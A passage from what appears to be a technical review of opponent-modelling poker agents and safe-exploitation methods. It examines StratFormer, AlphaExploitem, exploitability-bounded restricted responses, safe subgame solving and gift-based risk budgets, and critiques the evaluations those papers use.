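| Over-caller, strong (0.53) | 0 | +0.019 | +0.006 | +0.013 | 0.102 |
| Tight-passive, strong (0.53) | 0 | −0.000 | −0.047 | +0.046 | 0.038 |
| Loose-aggressive, strong (0.60) | 0 | +0.220 | +0.027 | +0.193 | 0.030 |
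| Maniac, strong (1.26) | 0 | +0.839 | +0.018 | +0.821 | 0.074 |

StratFormer beat the equilibrium baseline by 0.106 big blinds a hand on average, but most of this came from one opponent, the strong maniac, without which the average falls to 0.041. The agent won about two thirds of the maximum possible amount from the strong maniac, but only 4% of the maximum from the strong over-caller. It did worse than the baseline in four of the 12 comparisons. The largest shortfall was against the mild over-caller, and Caen and colleagues suggest that the agent bluffs too much against this opponent, who rarely folds.

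The margins of error are also too narrow. Caen and colleagues calculated them from three trials using the multiplier for a large sample (1.96), but the correct multiplier for three trials is 4.30. With margins 2.2 times as wide, five gains are still clear: those against both maniacs, the strong passive player, the strong loose-aggressive player and the mild tight-passive player. The loss to the mild over-caller is also still clear.

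How much the equilibrium weight contributes is unclear. A version without the weight or the separate modelling stage gained almost as much on average (+0.102) and did 0.101 worse than the baseline against equilibrium play. A version that doubled the maximum weight and applied it to more opponents should have done better against equilibrium play, but did 0.166 worse than the baseline. Each version had only one trial of 1,500 hands, so the figures may be mostly noise.

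Each of the 12 opponents kept to one strategy. StratFormer might be slow to detect a change in strategy because its 15 frequencies are calculated over all hands since the first. After 900 hands in one style and 100 in another, the new style makes up only a tenth of the record. The transformer can also use individual decisions from roughly the last 375 hands, which might help it react sooner.

### AlphaExploitem

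In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained their agent by reinforcement learning, so it has to learn for itself how to beat each opponent. They started from AlphaHoldem, a poker agent that learns by self-play and treats each hand as a separate game, and added a two-level memory. One transformer summarises each completed hand, including any cards the players revealed. A second turns these summaries into a description of the whole session. The agent combines this description with its cards and the betting in the current hand.

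The agent trains against a league of its strongest past versions, a buffer of other past versions, and a set of weak hand-written players. It learns with PPO in sessions of 100 hands.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the trained agent against the weak players from training and a second set it had never played. They also tested it with its memory masked. The table gives average winnings per hand. The equilibrium and best-response columns are averages of the figures the researchers calculated for each weak player. They use chips and big blinds interchangeably for these figures.

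| Weak players | With memory | Memory masked | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, from training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc hold'em, from training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc hold'em, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

With its memory, the agent won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy in every row, and the advantage was spread across opponents. The results are averages over eight training runs, which makes them more reliable than StratFormer's.

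Murgoci and colleagues' agent can exploit new opponents, but substantially less well than familiar ones. In Leduc hold'em, it won 72% of what a best response would win against familiar players and 60% against new ones. In Kuhn poker, its share fell from 94% to 49%. Murgoci and colleagues claim that the agent exploits new opponents as well as it exploits familiar ones. It did win slightly more from the new players in Leduc hold'em, but those players were also weaker.

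Murgoci and colleagues treat the gap between the first two columns as a minimum estimate of what the memory contributes. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) suggests more caution. It studies a different game, in which two players compete for food on a grid but can see only a few squares around them. Petran and Edelkamp's agent has a transformer that predicts where the opponent is heading and marks the likely destinations on a map. They compared this agent with one that had no such map, then blanked the trained agent's map.

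Where both agents had trained well, the agent's advantage usually came entirely from the map. In one setting, the agent collected 0.64 more food items per game than its rival when it had the map and 0.47 fewer when the map was blanked. Where training was difficult, the agent kept much of its advantage when the map was blanked, with a drop from 1.50 to 0.84 in one case. The opponent model had apparently helped the agent train stably, and the agent kept that benefit when it could no longer use the predictions.

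Petran and Edelkamp also warn that blanking an input can itself hurt performance, because the network has to act on an input unlike its training data. The gap in AlphaExploitem could therefore be larger than the memory's actual contribution, though this is less of a concern because the memory is also empty at the start of every session.

### Breaking even against equilibrium play

Both poker papers test safety by playing the agent against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds a hand worse than the baseline, which Caen and colleagues describe as near-equilibrium safety. Murgoci and colleagues report that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc hold'em and conclude that it plays robustly.

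A loss in this test does show that an agent is exploitable, but breaking even shows very little. If $\tau^*$ is an equilibrium strategy for the opponent, then

$$0\;\le\;v-u(\sigma,\tau^*)\;\le\;\text{exploitability}(\sigma).$$

The test measures the middle quantity, which is 0 whenever the agent uses only actions that tie for best against $\tau^*$. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper therefore scores 0 on the test, even though its exploitability is 1. The test detects outright mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, but not a lack of balance between reasonable actions.

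One of the weak Kuhn poker players in AlphaExploitem, the Maniac, always bets with a jack or a king if nobody has bet yet. With a queen, it checks and then calls any bet. Murgoci and colleagues calculate that an equilibrium strategy wins exactly 0 chips a hand from the Maniac, averaged over both seats, while a best response wins 0.25. The figures are the same for the very cautious Nit, so both players would pass the safety test with a perfect score.

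All 12 test opponents in the StratFormer study should pass this test, because Caen and colleagues changed only the probabilities of actions that the equilibrium strategy already mixes between. Those actions all earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent. As expected, the equilibrium strategy's winnings from the 12 opponents average almost exactly 0. The strong maniac is the most exploitable player in the study, with an exploitability of 1.26, but it lost only 0.018 a hand to the equilibrium strategy. StratFormer lost more, so by this test the maniac is safer.

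Training against an equilibrium opponent has the same weakness. Caen and colleagues argue that the best response to equilibrium play is equilibrium play, so this training should move StratFormer back towards safe play. But the program's target is a single action at each decision, so it has to pick one when several tie. The agent then learns to play that action much more often than the equilibrium strategy would.

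Another problem is that, because the agents have memory, a match against an equilibrium player doesn't test the exploitative policy whose safety is in doubt. After a few hundred hands against such a player, the agent plays as it has learned to play against equilibrium players. It switches to the exploitative policy, which is quite different, after a few hundred hands against a maniac.

Neither paper measures the adapted policy's exploitability directly, although both compute exact best responses to other players. One could fill the agent's memory with 250 hands against a particular opponent, record the probabilities it would use at each information set in the next hand, and compute the best response to them. Leduc hold'em is small enough to compute this exactly. Some other methods from 2026 check a counter-strategy's exploitability this way before playing it.

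The mild over-caller won 0.165 big blinds a hand from StratFormer, so StratFormer's exploitability over a match must be around that or higher, allowing for sampling error. That lower bound is about three times the 0.050 from the equilibrium test, even though the over-caller was not trying to exploit StratFormer.

### What counts as an unseen opponent

Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer on 12 opponents it hadn't faced in training, but these came from the same generator as the 50 training opponents. They set the strength of the distortion at random between 0 and 1 for the training opponents, and at 0.35 or 0.70, with new random noise, for the test opponents. The test therefore shows that the agent didn't just memorise 50 opponents, but not how it would cope with a kind of mistake that the generator never produces.

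AlphaExploitem's new players are a somewhat harder test because Murgoci and colleagues wrote them separately. Some are close variants of training opponents, such as a softer maniac that raises about 75% of the time instead of 95%. Others behave in new ways, such as mostly bluffing with weak hands and checking or calling with strong ones.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) train an agent that predicts several things about its opponent, including the opponent's next action and its effect on the agent's own future rewards. The agent also learns which predictions are most useful in each game. They test it separately against its training opponents and against opponents it never trained with. In a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game, all the methods they compared generally did worse against the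 unseen opponents.

Even completely separate sets can pose the same problem, as their Kuhn poker test shows. The agent always acts first, and two probabilities describe the opponent: $\eta$, how often it bluffs with a jack after the agent checks, and $\xi$, how often it calls a bet with a queen. At equilibrium, both are 1/3. From the payoffs, the agent's best response depends only on three comparisons:

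- With a jack, the agent should bluff if $\xi<1/3$.
- With a queen, it should check and then call a bet if $\eta>1/3$.
- With a king, it should bet at once if $\xi>\eta$, and otherwise check and call.

These comparisons divide the possible opponents into six regions, each with its own best response. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues drew one unseen opponent from each region. If their six training opponents also cover all the regions, as seems likely, the agent only has to recognise which of six learned responses to use, not devise a new one.

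Different parts of an agent can also train on different opponents. In Petran and Edelkamp's food game, the agent trained against an opponent called Greedy, but its prediction network had already been trained on recorded games by Greedy and another opponent, Simple. The table shows how much more food per game this agent collected than an agent without predictions, on the map with scattered food and in the more stable of two training settings. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

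| Test opponent | Which parts met it in training | Short vision | Long vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Policy and prediction network | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Simple | Prediction network only | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Tracker | Neither | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

Petran and Edelkamp note that Simple is new only to the policy. The tracker, which always has the agent's position and tries to block its nearest food, is new to both the policy and the prediction network, and against it the advantage almost disappears. They suggest this is because the tracker's target depends on the agent itself, so predicting it gives the agent little new information, whereas Greedy and Simple pursue particular pieces of food. This explanation is sensible, but the tracker's unfamiliarity could also explain the result. Training the prediction network on the tracker would help separate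 the two explanations.

For safety, the most important unseen opponents are those that choose their play in response to the agent. In 2022, Fu and colleagues tested adaptive opponents online, separately from seen and unseen ones. StratFormer faced only fixed strategies. AlphaExploitem's one changing opponent, in Kuhn poker, switched between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did. Neither the StratFormer nor the AlphaExploitem study trained an opponent to exploit the finished agent.

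## Checking each counter-strategy before playing it

An agent can calculate how exploitable a counter-strategy is before playing it. In Leduc hold'em, the exact calculation takes about three milliseconds. In Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), the agent makes this calculation and plays only counter-strategies whose exploitability is within a limit set in advance. Their paper is a July 2026 preprint, and all its experiments use very small games.

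Johanson and colleagues had also used exploitability to choose pin probabilities in 2007, but they did so in advance, typically for programs they had watched for millions of hands. An agent using CS-RNR starts the match knowing nothing about its opponent, and works as follows:

1. Play the current strategy, which is at first an approximate equilibrium strategy, and count the opponent's actions.
2. At set checkpoints (after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 of an 800-hand match), look for actions whose frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play.
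3. Build an opponent model that contains only these confirmed deviations and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy.
4. Compute restricted responses to the model at several pin probabilities.
5. Calculate the exploitability of each response, and play only one that is within the limit.

### Confirming that a deviation is real

Many situations in a poker match are too rare to give useful counts, so the agent groups similar ones into pools. In Leduc hold'em it uses 12 pools. It groups decisions by the opponent's private card before the public card appears, and afterwards by whether the opponent's hand is a pair, high or low. In both cases, it also separates decisions by whether the opponent faces a raise. When the opponent's card is hidden, the agent divides the observed action among the cards the opponent could hold. It tracks 30 action frequencies and compares them with frequencies calculated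 in the same way from 20,000 hands of equilibrium play.

The agent checks these frequencies repeatedly, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval calculated once has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the agent recalculates it at ten evenly spaced points as data comes in, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and with enough checks the agent would eventually find a weakness in an opponent that has none.

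Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a way to avoid this. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a limit on the chance that any of them ever misses. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the difference from ordinary intervals lies in the position of "for all $n$". If $f$ is the true frequency and $C_n$ is the interval after $n$ observations, an ordinary interval satisfies

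$$\text{for all } n:\quad \Pr(f\in C_n)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{for all } n:\ f\in C_n)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The agent can therefore check after every hand and stop at any point. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but Howard and colleagues show that they can stay within twice the ordinary width over a very large range of sample sizes.

With Li and Huang's main settings, the interval extends on either side of the observed frequency by

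$$w_n=0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(n/2)+0.72\ln(5.2/\alpha_{\text{cell}})}{n}},\qquad \alpha_{\text{cell}}=\frac{0.05}{30}.$$

The formula divides 0.05 by 30 because the agent tracks 30 frequencies at once. It gives a margin of ±0.35 after 40 observations, ±0.23 after 100 and ±0.07 after 1,000. For comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for a single frequency near one half is ±0.10 after 100 observations.

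The agent counts a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player folds 30% of the time in some pool, and the opponent has folded 70 times out of 100. The interval, 0.47 to 0.93, is entirely above 0.40, so the agent confirms that the opponent folds too much. It then uses the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium and assumes an excess of 0.17 rather than the observed 0.40.

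The model adds this 0.17 to the equilibrium probability of folding at every information set in the pool. Setting every probability to 0.47 instead would make the model predict too little folding at an information set where, for example, an equilibrium player folds 60% of the time.

Li and Huang put the chance of ever confirming a false deviation during a match at 5% or less. Their printed formula may allow 10%, because it has 5.2 where the two-sided interval of Howard and colleagues has 10.4. Both figures assume a fixed opponent and some simplifications about the pools. The pools can also hide real mistakes. In Guo's example, an opponent who folds the wrong hands, but about as often overall as an equilibrium player, may look normal in the public record.

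### Choosing a response within the limit

The agent computes its restricted responses in the 2009 data-biased form, in which the opponent can depart from the model at any decision. The available pin probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each checkpoint, the agent recomputes its response at the current pin probability, because the model has changed. If the new response exceeds the limit, the agent lowers the pin probability step by step until the response is within the limit. Otherwise it tries up to two higher levels, stopping if a response exceeds the limit. At a pin probability of 0, it plays the equilibrium strategy.

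This search can leave some of the permitted exploitability unused, because exploitability can jump as the pin probability rises. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, an agent with a limit of 0.2 would reject the response with an exploitability of 1/3 and play uniformly, gaining nothing. It could gain 0.1 a round and stay within the limit by playing the rejected response with probability 0.6 and playing uniformly otherwise.

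### Why a wrong model cannot break the limit

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $\sigma_t$ be the strategy that the ego-agent plays in hand $t$, $\tau_t$ whatever strategy the opponent uses, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. Then

$$u(\sigma_t,\tau_t)\;\ge\;\min_{\tau'}u(\sigma_t,\tau')\;=\;v-\text{exploitability}(\sigma_t)\;\ge\;v-\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because no opponent can lower the payoff more than the worst-case opponent, the second follows from the definition of exploitability, and the third holds because the counter-strategy passed the check. The average expected payoff over any number of hands is therefore also at least $v-\varepsilon$.

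This argument does not depend on the opponent model. The agent uses the model to propose a strategy, but calculates that strategy's exploitability against every possible opponent in the original game. If the model is wrong, the agent may try to exploit a weakness the opponent doesn't have and earn less than it would at equilibrium, but it still can't lose more than $\varepsilon$ a hand on average. This bound holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and everything in its memory, as long as the opponent can't see the agent's hidden cards or predict its random choices.

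The agent must play the strategy exactly as checked. If the program rounds small probabilities to zero or substitutes a default action, the calculated figure no longer applies. The check also needs the game value, which Li and Huang approximate with an equilibrium solver. If their value is wrong by at most $\eta$, the true limit is $\varepsilon+\eta$.

The 2007 restricted Nash response limits exploitability to $p/(1-p)$ times the gain against the model, whoever the real opponent is. Li and Huang are therefore too harsh on it when they say that earlier guarantees, unlike the direct check, get worse exactly when the opponent model is wrong. The direct check is more precise, though. The true exploitability is often far below the older bound, so an agent that measures it can use a higher $p$ when that adds little exploitability.

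### How much the schedule adds

The main test used 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, with ten 800-hand matches against each and a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. Half the opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand to a bet. The other half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The table gives the average gain over the last fifth of each match, calculated exactly from the strategies rather than from the cards dealt.

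| Ego-agent | Gain (chips a hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 of 24 | not given |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Switch to a best response once test bets pay off | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not limited |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, pin fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
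| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

The last three agents used the same opponent models, so the differences between them come from how they responded to those models. Mixing in a full best response gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability was 13.6 times the permitted level. Even when the model is close to equilibrium, a best response to it is extreme, and an agent that plays it half the time can still have up to half of the best response's exploitability.

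Most of this improvement in safety comes from the restricted response itself. With the pin fixed at 0.5 and no check at all, exploitability stayed below 0.15 anyway. Scheduling then added 0.016 chips a hand, about 8%, and Li and Huang report no significance test for that difference. Tests on a smaller set of six opponents make the same point:

| Ego-agent | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
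| Pin fixed at 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Pin fixed at 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR, limit 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Pin fixed at 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
| CS-RNR, limit 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.254 |

At similar levels of exploitability, the fixed pins gained about as much as CS-RNR. But the check lets the user choose the exploitability limit beforehand. Someone who fixed the pin at 0.7 would discover only afterwards that the agent had exceeded a limit of 0.15 by 65%. A fixed pin can also work for new opponents. When Li and Huang chose the best pin on one half of the opponents and tested it on the other, they got 0.5 whichever half they used to choose it, and exploitability stayed below 0.15, although nothing enforced that limit.

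The paper's main comparison is with the agent that switches to a best response. That agent gained less than a sixth as much as CS-RNR. It probes a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and commits only when its actual winnings confirm a profit. Against three opponents, it never gathered enough evidence to commit, kept taking losses on its probes and lost overall. It is a weaker comparison than the fixed pin because it needs much more evidence before it acts.

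Nearly all the gain comes from the opponents with isolated blunders. The fixed pin of 0.5 gained 0.370 a hand from them and only 0.017 from those who deviated slightly everywhere. CS-RNR departed from equilibrium against just two of the 12 slight deviators. This is disappointing because Li and Huang use slight deviators to motivate their method.

### Opponents who set traps

An opponent might feign a weakness, wait for the agent to respond, then punish the response. Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em with an opponent that first deviated strongly from equilibrium and later switched to a best response to the agent. Over the match, CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while the same agent without a limit lost an average of 1.25, and as much as 3.24 on individual hands.

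A second opponent knows the agent's strategy and plays an exact best response to it in every hand. CS-RNR's largest expected loss in any hand was 0.0633, which equaled its calculated exploitability in that hand, as the theory predicts. Without the limit, the agent lost 1.79 a hand. The last opponent plays an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then starts making mistakes, which tests whether the agent notices the change. The agent didn't notice and kept playing an equilibrium strategy.

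Each type of opponent played five runs of 800 hands in three games, for a total of 36,000 hands. In every hand, the agent's expected loss was no more than the exploitability calculated for its strategy, allowing 0.005 for numerical error.

This audit is useful for checking the program, but it adds little evidence for the guarantee. If the best-response calculation is right, no opponent can violate the limit, however many hands they play. The 36,000 hands are also far from independent, because the agent can change its strategy only six times per match. The audit therefore covers at most 315 strategies. In the Leduc tests, none of these had exploitability above 0.069, which is less than half the limit.

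The limit also applies to each hand separately, so an agent that played at an exploitability of 0.15 for a whole 800-hand match could lose 120 chips on average. CS-RNR has no rule for playing more cautiously after a run of losses.

### Weaknesses the agent never confirms

The conservative intervals protect the agent from false alarms but also make it slow to react. After 800 hands of Leduc hold'em, a pool contains between 40 and 155 observations. Even with 155, the interval is ±0.18, so the observed frequency has to differ from equilibrium by 0.28 before the agent reacts. If the opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the formula above requires about 860 observations to confirm it, or about 4,400 hands in the busiest pool.

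For longer matches, Li and Huang switched to intervals that shrink faster when an action is very rare or very common, and halved the margin to 0.05. With these settings, CS-RNR responded to one of the 12 slight deviators in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. Two of the seven responses lost about 0.002 chips a hand. This is within the limit, but it shows that responding to a confirmed deviation is not always profitable.

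In another version of Leduc hold'em, with five ranks of card instead of three, a best response would have earned an average of 0.38 chips a hand from the 12 slight deviators. After 5,000 hands, CS-RNR had responded to four of them and averaged 0.007 chips a hand, under 2% of the best-response average.

Large blunders can be just as hard to find if they occur in rare situations. Li and Huang designed 12 opponents with isolated blunders in the five-rank game, and kept three whose mistakes were too rare to detect in a short sample. A best response would have earned 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand against each. CS-RNR earned nothing from any of them in 800 hands because it never collected enough observations. Since Li and Huang selected these opponents for their rare mistakes, the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

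A rare mistake can be worth this much because a best response steers the game towards it. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy until it has evidence may rarely reach the situations where the opponent makes the mistake, so it never gets that evidence. Guo's method addresses a related problem by probing the opponent while limiting its losses. CS-RNR could use part of its permitted exploitability to probe too, but the current version doesn't.

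The method did better in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that Li and Huang tested with one three-sided die per player. It gained 0.181 a hand and captured at least 67% of the available gain from opponents whose deviations it confirmed. Both players reveal their dice after every hand, so the agent can count actions accurately. Against 12 opponents that had learned the game by themselves rather than being designed with flaws, the method gained only 0.0065 a hand, compared with 0.0055 when the pin was fixed at 0.5.

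### Why the game has to be small

To check a candidate, the agent must find the opponent's best response in the complete game. In Leduc hold'em, which has 288 information sets if suits are treated as equivalent, this takes 3 milliseconds, while computing the candidate takes 6.6 seconds. In the five-rank game, the check takes 12 milliseconds and computing the candidate takes 35 seconds. The check is therefore a tiny part of the computing time, as long as the program can go through the whole game.

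In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a program that examined a billion states per second would need 28 years to examine them all. Milec and colleagues note that no current method can compute a best response in a large game while playing it.

Training an exploiter would take much less computation, but if the exploiter missed a weakness, the agent would accept a strategy that should have failed the check. The agent needs an upper bound on exploitability. Li and Huang name reliable approximate checks for full-size poker as a main direction for future work.

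### Limiting risk while re-solving part of a game

Programs for large poker games compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called the blueprint. During play, they use subgame solving to improve it for the part of the game they have reached. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the best strategy in a subgame may depend on parts of the game that the players never reached. With suitable precautions, however, re-solving a subgame never makes the blueprint more exploitable. Several researchers have tried to keep some of this protection while exploiting an opponent.

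In 2022, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, proposed Safe Exploitation Search (SES). It uses an estimate of which hands the opponent holds on reaching the subgame. An opponent who raises too often with weak cards, for example, will arrive with weak cards more often than an equilibrium player. Let $\hat p(I)$ be the estimated probability of hand $I$, and let $m(I)$ be the improvement in the agent's worst-case result against that hand, compared with the blueprint. SES chooses the subgame strategy that maximises

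$$\beta\sum_I\hat p(I)\,m(I)+(1-\beta)\min_I m(I).$$

The first part improves the average result against the hands the opponent probably has, the second protects the agent if the estimate is wrong, and the weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

SES assumes the opponent will play its best within the subgame, rather than predicting how it will play there. This makes SES much less sensitive to estimation errors. Liu and colleagues compared it with a variant that uses a full opponent model throughout the subgame. With a small error in the estimate and full weight on exploitation, the variant's exploitability rose from 29 to 981 on their scale, and it lost 89 a hand to the opponent it was meant to exploit. SES's exploitability rose to 55, and it won 3.3 a hand.

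Their safety theorem is weaker than it first appears. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the blueprint's estimate of what the opponent's hands are worth, and $\kappa$ the largest relative difference between a hand's estimated probability and its equilibrium probability. Compared with the least exploitable strategy that keeps the blueprint outside the subgames, SES adds at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\kappa+1)\beta}$$

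to exploitability, provided that the denominator is positive. If the opponent holds some hand twice as often as an equilibrium player would, $\kappa$ is at least 1 and the theorem says nothing once $\beta$ reaches 1/3. At $\beta=0.3$, the bound is already ten times as large as it is without exploitation. So the bound is loosest against the opponents who differ most from equilibrium, who are often the ones most worth exploiting.

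SES also gives up a lot of potential gain. Milec and colleagues found that in Leduc hold'em it won only slightly more than the equilibrium strategy that does best against the given opponent, and often less. In a game with no hidden information, there are no hands to estimate, so SES cannot exploit the opponent at all.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different standard, called adaptation safety. Because the blueprint in a large game is already exploitable, the standard requires only that adapting not make it more so. The paper's method, OX-Search, maximises the average improvement $\sum_I\hat p(I)\,m(I)$ while keeping $m(I)\ge 0$ for every hand. A bad estimate $\hat p$ can therefore reduce the gain but can't raise exploitability above the blueprint's, apart from a small solver error.

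In one rock-paper-scissors example, the blueprint plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each. Its exploitability is 0.25, and it loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. If the agent instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, it wins 0.25 a round from this opponent at the same exploitability.

OX-Search's room for exploitation comes entirely from flaws in its blueprint. With a uniform blueprint, it would have to play uniformly against every opponent, whereas CS-RNR with a limit of 1/3 could gain 1/6 a round from the rock-heavy opponent. OX-Search also guarantees only that the agent is no worse than its blueprint, and in a game too large for an exact best response, nobody knows how bad the blueprint is.

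OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint in tests on Leduc hold'em and Flop Hold'em, a larger game that ends after the second betting round. Ge and colleagues found that a restricted response won more in Leduc hold'em when the opponent model was nearly right, but did much worse as the model's errors grew.

*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026), a preprint, describes a way to check re-solved subgame strategies in games with three or more players, where the usual two-player protection fails. After re-solving a subgame, the program computes each opponent's best response within that subgame only and uses the results to bound how much more any player could now gain by changing strategy. If the bound is too high, the program keeps the blueprint strategy.

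In three-player Kuhn poker, replacing one player's subgame strategy with a best response raised this possible gain by more than 0.02 in 80% of cases, compared with 29% for a standard re-solving method. The check rejected every change that exceeded 0.02, but it also rejected many harmless ones, accepting only 41% of the standard method's changes. In a separate test with a subgame of fixed size, the check took about 2 milliseconds regardless of the size of the rest of the game, while the time for the exact calculation rose to 145 milliseconds as the game grew.

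That makes checking more practical in large games, but it doesn't yet work for programs that look only a few moves ahead, because best responses still have to be computed to the end of the subgame. If a program stops early and relies on estimated values, it may underestimate what an opponent could gain. Li and Huang describe this as the main open problem. Like other measures for games with more than two players, their bound also doesn't limit how much the adapting player could lose.

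## Limiting the loss over a whole match, even when the opponent changes

Even when each strategy's exploitability is limited, losses can add up from hand to hand. An agent can instead set a loss budget for the whole match and decide when to use it. Researchers have based such budgets on the opponent's past mistakes, a small fixed stake, and how far the agent's play departs from a reference strategy.

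### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, studied whether an agent can exploit an opponent and still expect at least the game value from every match. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. They found that it is possible if the opponent makes a certain kind of mistake, which they call a gift. An opponent's strategy $\tau$ is a gift if some equilibrium strategy $\sigma^*$ earns more than the game value against it:

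$$u(\sigma^*,\tau)>v.$$

The agent takes no risk in collecting a gift, because $\sigma^*$ still guarantees $v$ against every other opponent. It can risk the extra amount later.

One of their algorithms is called RWYWE, for "risk what you've won in expectation". It keeps a budget $k_t$, which starts at 0, and repeats three steps:

1. Among strategies with exploitability of at most $k_t$, play the one that earns the most against the opponent model.
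2. Observe the opponent's action $b_t$.
3. Set $k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,b_t)-v$.

No action by the opponent can cost the agent more than $k_t$ in round $t$, so the budget never becomes negative. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\sigma_t,b_t)-v\bigr]=k_{T+1}\ge 0,$$

so the agent expects at least $v$ a round over the match, whatever the opponent does. Unlike a fixed limit per hand, this lets the agent play very exploitable strategies once it has earned enough.

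The payoff $u(\sigma_t,b_t)$ in the third step is an average over the agent's own random choices. An agent that counted its actual winnings instead would not be safe. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random in the first round. If it wins a point by luck, which happens a third of the time, it risks that point by playing paper in the second round. Otherwise, it plays uniformly again. If the opponent plays scissors in the second round, the agent's expected payoff is 0 in the first round and $-1/3$ in the second, so it expects to lose a third of a point overall.

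The opponent might also have a fourth option, a fumble, which gives the agent 0.3 points whatever the agent plays. A single fumble raises the budget to 0.3, so the agent can play paper with probability 0.3 and uniformly otherwise. If the opponent then plays scissors, the budget returns to 0. If the opponent plays rock, the budget doubles to 0.6, and another rock takes it to 1.2. The agent can now play paper every time, because a full best response needs a budget of only 1. A small gift can therefore allow a lot of exploitation, provided that the opponent model is right.

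Another of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, BEFEWP, instead saves its budget until it covers a full best response. Until then, it plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the opponent model.

In poker, the agent sees only part of the opponent's strategy. For example, it sees that the opponent folded a certain hand, but not what the opponent would have done with other hands. It therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation it didn't observe, and credits itself with the resulting payoff. The agent may underestimate the gifts it has received this way, but it won't overestimate them.

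McCracken and Bowling had used a similar budget in 2004, but increased it each round by a shrinking amount such as $\beta/t$. These increases total about $7.5\beta$ after 1,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing slowly. The agent's possible loss therefore has no fixed limit, although its average loss per round approaches zero.

### Games without gifts

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Uniform play is its only equilibrium strategy, as *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) notes, and it earns 0 against every opponent. The budget therefore stays at 0, and the agent never departs from equilibrium.

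The same problem arises in any game where the agent's only equilibrium strategy earns the same against every action the opponent could take. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that any deviation from equilibrium adds risk in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a strategy that misses at most $1-\lambda$ of the payoff available from a correct belief about the opponent must risk at least $1+\lambda$ if the belief is wrong. Lowering the limit on missed payoff therefore raises the minimum risk by the same amount.

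Some mistakes in poker, such as folding the best possible hand, are gifts, but many exploitable habits aren't. The Maniac and the Nit in the AlphaExploitem tests, for instance, gave no gifts, since both broke even against equilibrium play.

### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy. In large games, an agent usually has only an approximate one, so it might earn less than the game value even before it tries to exploit its opponent.

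In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy $\sigma_0$:

$$v'=\min_{\tau}u(\sigma_0,\tau).$$

They call a strategy prime-safe if it guarantees at least $v'$. Their adaptation of BEFEWP plays $\sigma_0$ until its budget covers the possible loss from playing the best response to the opponent model. It measures both the budget and this loss relative to $v'$ instead of $v$.

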